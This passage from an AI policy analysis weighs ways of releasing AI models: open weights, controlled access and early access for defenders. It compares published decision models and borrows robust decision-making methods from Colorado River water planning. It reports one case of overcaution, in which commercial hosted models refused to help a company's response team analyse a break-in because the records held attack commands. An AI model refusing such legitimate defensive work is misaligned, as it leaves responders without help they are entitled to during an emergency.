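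| Time and cost for different defenders to get a substitute they can legally use | Dates of announcement, hosted access, published weights and first working use; license and hardware costs |
| Time from access to tested, deployed protection | For each flaw, dates of discovery, tested patch, shipping and installation |
| Number of attackers enabled only by easy public release, and the harm they do | Incident reports that identify the AI model and how the attacker got it; cost of removing safeguards |
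| Extra defense from wider participation, and the relative cost of attack and protection | Repairs by people outside the selected group, without duplicates; matched costs of exploits and patches |
| How often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an override takes, and whether sensitive data can stay in-house | Refusal logs, override times and data-handling terms |

The third quantity is probably the easiest to measure, since software companies already record when they find and fix flaws. Mozilla started this round of work with AI models in February and shipped the 271 fixes in April, less than three months later. Selected defenders in Commey's baseline take 4.8 months on average. But Mozilla has a professional security team and a product that most people update regularly, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a volunteer who maintains a library used in thousands of other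 programs could fix flaws.

One case bears on the sixth quantity. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team tried to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records in-house. This shows that safeguards can block defenders during an emergency, but we can't tell from one case whether that happens once in ten attempts or once in a thousand. Providers could calculate the rate from their own logs if they could tell which refused requests were legitimate.

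How long attackers take to get a model's weights will stay harder to measure, because records will contain only detected thefts. Any average based on those records could be too long, since an undetected theft may have given an attacker access months earlier.

### What one release cannot show

Even perfect records of a release would cover only the policy that the developer chose. For a given AI model and year, let H(open) be the harm that follows if the developer publishes the weights, and H(control) the harm if it keeps control. The developer wants to know:

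effect of publishing = H(open) − H(control)

Only one of the two terms can ever be observed, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, OpenAI saw no strong evidence that GPT-2 was misused. The staged release might have prevented misuse, or there might have been little to prevent.

The first invented release table put the chance of a serious attack within a year at 2% under controlled access and 5% under open weights. If the developer keeps control, a year without an attack has a 98% chance of happening if the table is right, and a 95% chance if the risk is 5% with or without control. Someone who thought these two explanations equally likely should, after such a year, give the table a 50.8% probability of being right, so the year provides almost no evidence that control reduces the risk.

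More years of data would eventually show whether the risk with control in place is nearer 2% or 5%. But they could never show whether control cut the risk from 5% to 2% or whether the risk would have been 2% anyway, because both possibilities predict the same outcomes as long as the developer keeps control.

Comparing models released in different ways does not solve the problem, because developers choose a release policy partly by how dangerous they think the model is. OpenAI published gpt-oss after judging that it added little danger, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after judging that it added a lot. If more attacks followed Mythos Preview than gpt-oss, restriction would look harmful even if it had prevented many others. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients.

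Releases also affect one another. Attacks in September 2026 might depend on Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the repairs that Glasswing partners had made, so nobody can attribute the month's total to one developer's decision. Meteorologists could learn about hurricane seeding by watching unseeded storms, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private.

Researchers can still run experiments on parts of the problem. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit a published fix, which did not require knowing what would have happened without the model. Commey suggests matched trials of incident response, which could measure how much provider refusals slow defenders.

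A developer could also estimate how much early access helps defenders. When it has more suitable applicants than places, it could admit them in random order and compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups have repaired after three months. The comparison would understate the benefit if both groups use the same software, because the early group's repairs would also protect the late group. It would also cover only defenders, so estimates of what attackers would have done without the restriction would still depend on capability tests and judgment.

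## Testing release advice against changed assumptions

Analysts can change a release model's assumptions and see whether its advice changes, though they cannot tell which model is right even from good records of past releases. An easy way to start is to compare the existing models, since their assumptions are very different.

### The release models side by side

| Model | Options | Other actors | Substitutes | Benefits counted | Objective | Verdict |
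|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landolt and colleagues | Public release, embargo, early access for 1–48 weeks | One defender, one adversary | None | Less damage from attacks | Defender's welfare minus the lab's cost of delay | Early access |
| Commey | Controlled access, defender-first window, two kinds of open weights | Sophisticated adversaries, opportunists, defenders | Adversaries and defenders find them at different speeds | Defense and ordinary use | Society's welfare | Depends on the inputs |
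| Xu and colleagues | Degree of openness, fee | A rival developer, a company that adapts the model | A rival's model, as competition for customers | Profits and consumers' gains | Developer's profit, with welfare used to judge laws | Requiring full openness can help or harm |
| Qiu and colleagues | Degree of openness | A regulator, a company that adapts the model | None | Revenue and reputation | Developer's profit | Strong models stay closed unless penalties are high |
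| Greenblatt | Open weights or hosted access | Amateur makers of biological weapons, outside researchers | None | Economic output, safety research, public awareness | Lives and output, including later AI risks | Harmful on misuse alone, probably beneficial overall |

(The table leaves out Gan's model of development pace and the diagrams of AI catastrophe, which do not compare ways of releasing a finished AI model.)

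An analyst can use a decision model to compare only the options it includes. The two economic models include neither attackers nor a period when defenders get access first, so even correct inputs could not lead to the advice to give defenders a head start. Landolt and colleagues leave out controlled access, so their game cannot show whether controlled access is better than early access. Commey also points to a model by Andjela Mladenovic, Aaron Courville and Gauthier Gidel in which competing labs choose how open to be while they are still developing their AI models. An analyst who starts with a finished AI model leaves out that choice.

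### Win rates of 95% and 31%

Landolt and colleagues found early access best in 80% to 95% of their random draws, depending on the release. Commey found a defender-first window best at 31.3% of the points tested. These percentages cover different sets of cases, so they are not rival estimates of how often early access is the right choice.

The random draws varied only the AI models' success rates, and public release was the only serious alternative to early access. Commey's test also varied how soon adversaries find a substitute and how much is lost through delay, and it compared the window with three competing options.

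The additional policies explain only part of the gap. In Commey's model, a window of zero length is the same as publishing safeguarded weights immediately. At the 43.6% of points where safeguarded weights won, no window would have done better. So even without the other two policies, the window could have won at no more than 56.4% of the points. The rest of the gap comes from differences in which assumptions each test varied.

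Early access can therefore do well whenever adversaries have no other source, but lose in most of a wider set of cases where they often have one. A developer has to decide which set resembles its own situation, and can't use either percentage to do so.

### Moving an assumption from one model to the other

The calculations in this part are illustrations that neither paper makes, and they combine inputs that nobody designed to fit together.

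For the Mythos Preview release, Landolt and colleagues calculated a window of 168 days, or 0.46 years, assuming adversaries have no substitute. Commey's head-start formula allows for substitutes and gives the chance that selected defenders deploy protection in time. The table uses the rates from Commey's baseline and from the example in which a window hardly helps.

| Defenders' deployment rate | Adversaries' substitution rate | Chance of success in 168 days | Chance if there were no substitutes |
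|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 a year | 0.95 a year | 58% | 68% |
| 0.5 a year | 4 a year | 10% | 21% |

In the first row, substitutes lower the chance of success by about a sixth, which would probably not change the advice to give defenders early access. In the original game, the window adds 3.48 units and the delay subtracts 1.2, so public release would do better only if substitutes removed more than about two thirds of the gain. The second row is more worrying because these defenders take two years on average to deploy protection, so most would miss the window even if adversaries had no substitute.

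Faster deployment also helps more than a longer window. If the other inputs stay as in the first row, doubling the deployment rate raises the chance of success to 79%, while doubling the window to 336 days raises it to 69%.

The reverse test adds to Commey's model the assumption that only the lab can supply the capability. The scores below come from the published formulas, with all other inputs at their baseline values.

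| Who can find a substitute | Defender-first window | Safeguarded open weights | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries and defenders (baseline) | −1.07 | −1.11 | −1.46 |
| Nobody | −0.80 | −1.11 | −1.15 |
| Only defenders | −0.80 | −1.11 | −0.50 |

If nobody can find a substitute, the window's small lead becomes a large one, and the two models agree. But if defenders can find a substitute and adversaries cannot, perhaps because rival companies check their customers carefully, controlled access wins easily. (The best window in both of these cases is two years, the longest the model allows.)

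Neither original test could have produced this last result. The game doesn't include controlled access as an option, and Commey's ranges exclude the case where defenders can find substitutes but adversaries can't find any. The choice of options and the assumption about substitutes need testing together, because the effect of each depends on the other.

### Adding a third option to the invented example

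The hypothetical developer that put the probability of serious misuse uplift at 10% had only two options, controlled access and open weights. Controlled access was better if the developer counted all the harm done with its model, but counting only the 30% of that harm that the release added made open weights better.

Now suppose it can also give defenders early access before publishing the weights. This option has a benefit of 90. If there is uplift, it causes harm of 200, compared with 600 from immediate release, because defenders fix many flaws first.

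| Option | All harm done with the model | Only the added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 40 | 82 |
| Controlled access | 56 | 58.8 |
| Defender-first window, harm of 200 | 70 | 84 |
| Defender-first window, harm of 600 | 30 | 72 |

When harm is 200, the defender-first window is the best option under both baselines, so the developer no longer has to settle which harm to count. But if early access does not reduce harm, as in the last row, the developer must again choose between controlled access and open weights, and that choice depends on the baseline. Adding the defender-first window replaced a dispute about responsibility with a factual question about how much early access helps.

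*Break-even analysis* makes that question precise by finding the level of harm at which the advice changes. If all harm counts, the window beats controlled access as long as its harm is below 340. If only added harm counts, it beats open weights as long as its harm is below about 267. Early access therefore has to reduce harm by at least 56% to win under both baselines. A developer only needs to know whether the true figure is safely below 267, not whether it is exactly 200.

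The 30% threshold at which Klima and colleagues preferred storm shutters to hurricane pumps came from the same method.

The example can also produce very different win rates, depending on the ranges assumed. If there are no substitutes and the harm under early access is between 100 and 300, the defender-first window wins in every case. If the harm ranges from 0 to 600, and the share of it that would happen anyway ranges from 0 to 100%, the window wins in 49% of cases, assuming the cases are evenly spread.

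### Minimax regret

Break-even analysis becomes unwieldy when many inputs are uncertain. If the developer cannot assign probabilities to them either, it can compare the options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same circumstances:

regret(a, s) = maxᵦ U(b, s) − U(a, s)

Here U(a, s) is the value of option a if circumstances s hold, and b runs over all the options. The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. A more cautious rule, max-min, selects the option with the best worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the climate and the economy, describes max-min as often too conservative.

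Suppose the developer counts only added harm. It doesn't know whether substitutes account for none or 70% of the harm, or whether early access works. Each cell gives an option's value, with its regret in brackets.

| Circumstances | Open weights | Controlled access | Defender-first window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitutes, early access works | 40 (30) | 56 (14) | 70 (0) |
| No substitutes, early access fails | 40 (16) | 56 (0) | 30 (26) |
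| 70% from substitutes, early access works | 82 (2) | 58.8 (25.2) | 84 (0) |
| 70% from substitutes, early access fails | 82 (0) | 58.8 (23.2) | 72 (10) |
| Largest regret | 30 | 25.2 | 26 |

Minimax regret favors controlled access, just ahead of the defender-first window. Max-min also favors controlled access, which is never worth less than 56. But if all four circumstances are equally likely, the defender-first window has the highest average, at 64. People who accept the same table can therefore reach different recommendations by using different rules.

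Minimax regret is meant to protect against wrong assumptions, but adding an option can also change how it ranks the existing ones. Without the defender-first window, the largest regret would be 16 for open weights and 23.2 for controlled access, so the rule would favor open weights. Adding the window switches the advice to controlled access, even though the rule does not select the window itself. Under expected value, a new option may rank first, but it never changes the order of the old ones.

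The minimax regret rule is still useful when researchers disagree about a model's form. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy. The paper averages over the uncertain inputs within each version of a climate-economy model but assigns no probabilities to the versions themselves. It then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all versions, which favors cutting emissions faster.

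An analyst could treat rival release models in the same way, but would first have to put their results on a common scale. One unit in *The Oracle's Gambit* is a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. Commey's units have no such meaning, so the analyst would have to choose a conversion rate, which would be another framing decision.

### Robust decision making and scenario discovery

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed robust decision making for problems in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the right model. The method starts with proposed options and looks for the assumptions under which they fail, whereas the usual approach is to agree on assumptions first and then calculate the best option.

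1. The people involved define their objectives, options and uncertainties, and choose models that connect them.
2. Analysts run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each of which is one complete set of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure. This step is called scenario discovery, because the scenarios come out of the results instead of being written beforehand.
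4. Everyone compares what the options gain and lose under those conditions.
5. They change the options or add new ones, often ones that adapt as events unfold, and repeat the test.

The US government recently used these methods to decide how to run the Colorado River's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, after the existing rules expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the agency applied them in its draft environmental study. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods to which robust decision making belongs.)

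The agency ran each of five options through 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It then ranked the options by the share of futures in which they met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month until 2060. If the lake falls below 3,490 feet, its dam can no longer generate electricity.

For scenario discovery, an algorithm looked for the measure of river flow that best predicted whether an option would meet its goal, and the level that separated success from failure. It aimed for thresholds at which the option met its goal in about 90% of the futures where the algorithm predicted it would. Under an option called Supply Driven, it found that Lake Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet if flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. (An acre-foot of water covers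 an acre one foot deep.) Flow averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021, the driest ten years on record. People can therefore see that the option would probably fail if those ten years were repeated, without having to agree on a forecast.

The Bureau of Reclamation warns that the percentage of futures in which something goes wrong depends heavily on which futures the analysts include, as Commey's shares did. It considers the 11.9 million threshold more reliable because the threshold doesn't require any one set of futures to be correct. That seems right, but the threshold still depends somewhat on the set. The 90% is a share of the tested futures, so adding many very wet ones could lower the threshold.

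The Bureau of Reclamation added a sixth option in July 2026. Its *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) recommends a ten-year framework under which officials would normally issue new operating rules every two years. The table shows how five of the options performed over the next ten years in the driest futures, when flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year. It omits the option of taking no new action, which gave minimal protection.

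| Option | Largest planned cut in deliveries, in million acre-feet a year | Months with Lake Powell above 3,500 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 72% |
| Preferred framework | 3.6 | 62% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 20% |

The options that protect the reservoir best also impose large cuts on water users. Simulation could not determine how to weigh one against the other, and officials judged that the preferred framework struck an appropriate balance. *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona* (Snider, 2026) reported that the plan might lead to a legal fight, but the Interior Department (2026) adopted it in August.

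The Colorado case is good evidence that the methods can reveal a weakness in a specific option and make the trade-offs clear. We can't yet tell whether the methods lead to better decisions, because the new rules have not taken effect. The adaptive form of the final plan resembles what robust decision making recommends, but the agency also had a political reason for choosing it, since the seven states that share the river had failed to agree on a longer plan.

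For the invented developer, scenario discovery would produce a rule such as "the defender-first window is best whenever early access reduces harm by at least 56% and no more than 70% of the harm would happen anyway." Commey's code is public, so someone could search its results for similar rules. One of them would probably include the productivity of widely distributed defenders, because the share of points at which safeguarded open weights won rose from 26.8% to 60.4% across its range.

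### Uses in AI policy

Some AI policy work already recommends parts of this approach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around a single date. It also recommends choosing in advance which observable developments should trigger a revision. For instance, planners should revise scenarios that assume slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. This advice concerns preparing for AI progress, but a developer could use similar triggers to reopen a release decision.

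Of the tests run on the release models, Commey's come closest to robust decision making. But they use the same four policies throughout, so they leave out the step in which people use the failures to design a better policy.

According to Touzet and colleagues, researchers often develop AI risk scenarios separately from numerical risk estimates. Scenario discovery could help connect the two, because it derives scenarios from a model's numerical results. The model would still need to include the important causes of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists the structure and scope of such models among its open questions.

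### Who chooses the futures?

All these methods still rely on an analyst to choose the futures, the options and the goals. A thousand futures can look thorough even if all of them leave out the same thing. In the hurricane case, running more wind speeds through the 1972 model would never have revealed a problem with storm surge. A large number of tests may even do harm if it leads readers to trust the frame more than they should.

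Defenders of the methods reply that people can at least see these choices and challenge them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues for using several models and for developing solutions jointly with the people affected. From late 2023, the Colorado River study let anyone use a public website to design reservoir rules, set their own goals and test the rules in thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. The Bureau of Reclamation credits the website with a major role in shaping the Maximum Operational Flexibility option, which protected Lake Powell best in the driest futures.

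This supports the reply fairly strongly, because outside participation changed the list of options and the new option mattered. But the agency still controlled what went into the official comparison. It tested early proposals from two groups of states and concluded that neither was an adequate basis for running the reservoirs together. The preferred framework appeared only in the final study, months after the public comment period on the draft ended.

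The river study took years, but an AI developer has less time because a rival may publish a substitute within months. The developer also has more to keep secret, since detailed results from a test of hacking ability could help attackers. But outsiders don't need those details to point out that the analysis omits the option of controlled access, leaves out volunteers who maintain software, or counts only the company's revenue. A developer could publish its options, actors, baseline and objective even if it kept some of the numbers private.

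### A procedure for a release review

A review could expose framing effects in seven steps:

1. Before anyone opens an existing release model, each reviewer separately lists the options, the affected groups and the objectives. Some reviewers should come from outside the company. The group then combines the lists.
2. The reviewers write down the frame they will start from. Commey proposes a release memorandum that names the time horizon, the groups affected, and each group's chance of getting the capability with and without release. The memorandum should also state the baseline, whose benefits count, and the rule for choosing.
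3. Analysts calculate the best option with at least two models that differ in form. In one, only the developer might be able to supply the capability, while in the other, attackers and defenders can find substitutes.
4. They change the framing choices one at a time and then in pairs, by adding and removing options and actors, switching the baseline, and lengthening the horizon. They record every change that produces a different winner, and by how much it wins.
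5. For each reversal that depends on a fact, they calculate the break-even value and ask what evidence could show which side of it the truth lies on. If a reversal depends on a value judgment, such as whether to count harm that would have happened anyway, a named person or board decides and gives reasons.
6. The reviewers look for a new option that avoids some of the reversals, such as hosted access for three months followed by a second review, and test it in the same way.
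7. The developer publishes the frame, the reversals and the reasons for its choice, along with the events that would reopen the decision. Commey suggests four: the release of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and failure to deploy promised protection.

If the hypothetical developer chose a defender-first window, it would also need a rule for when to pause the planned release of the weights. It could pause if defenders were repairing too few flaws to reduce the expected harm by 56%.
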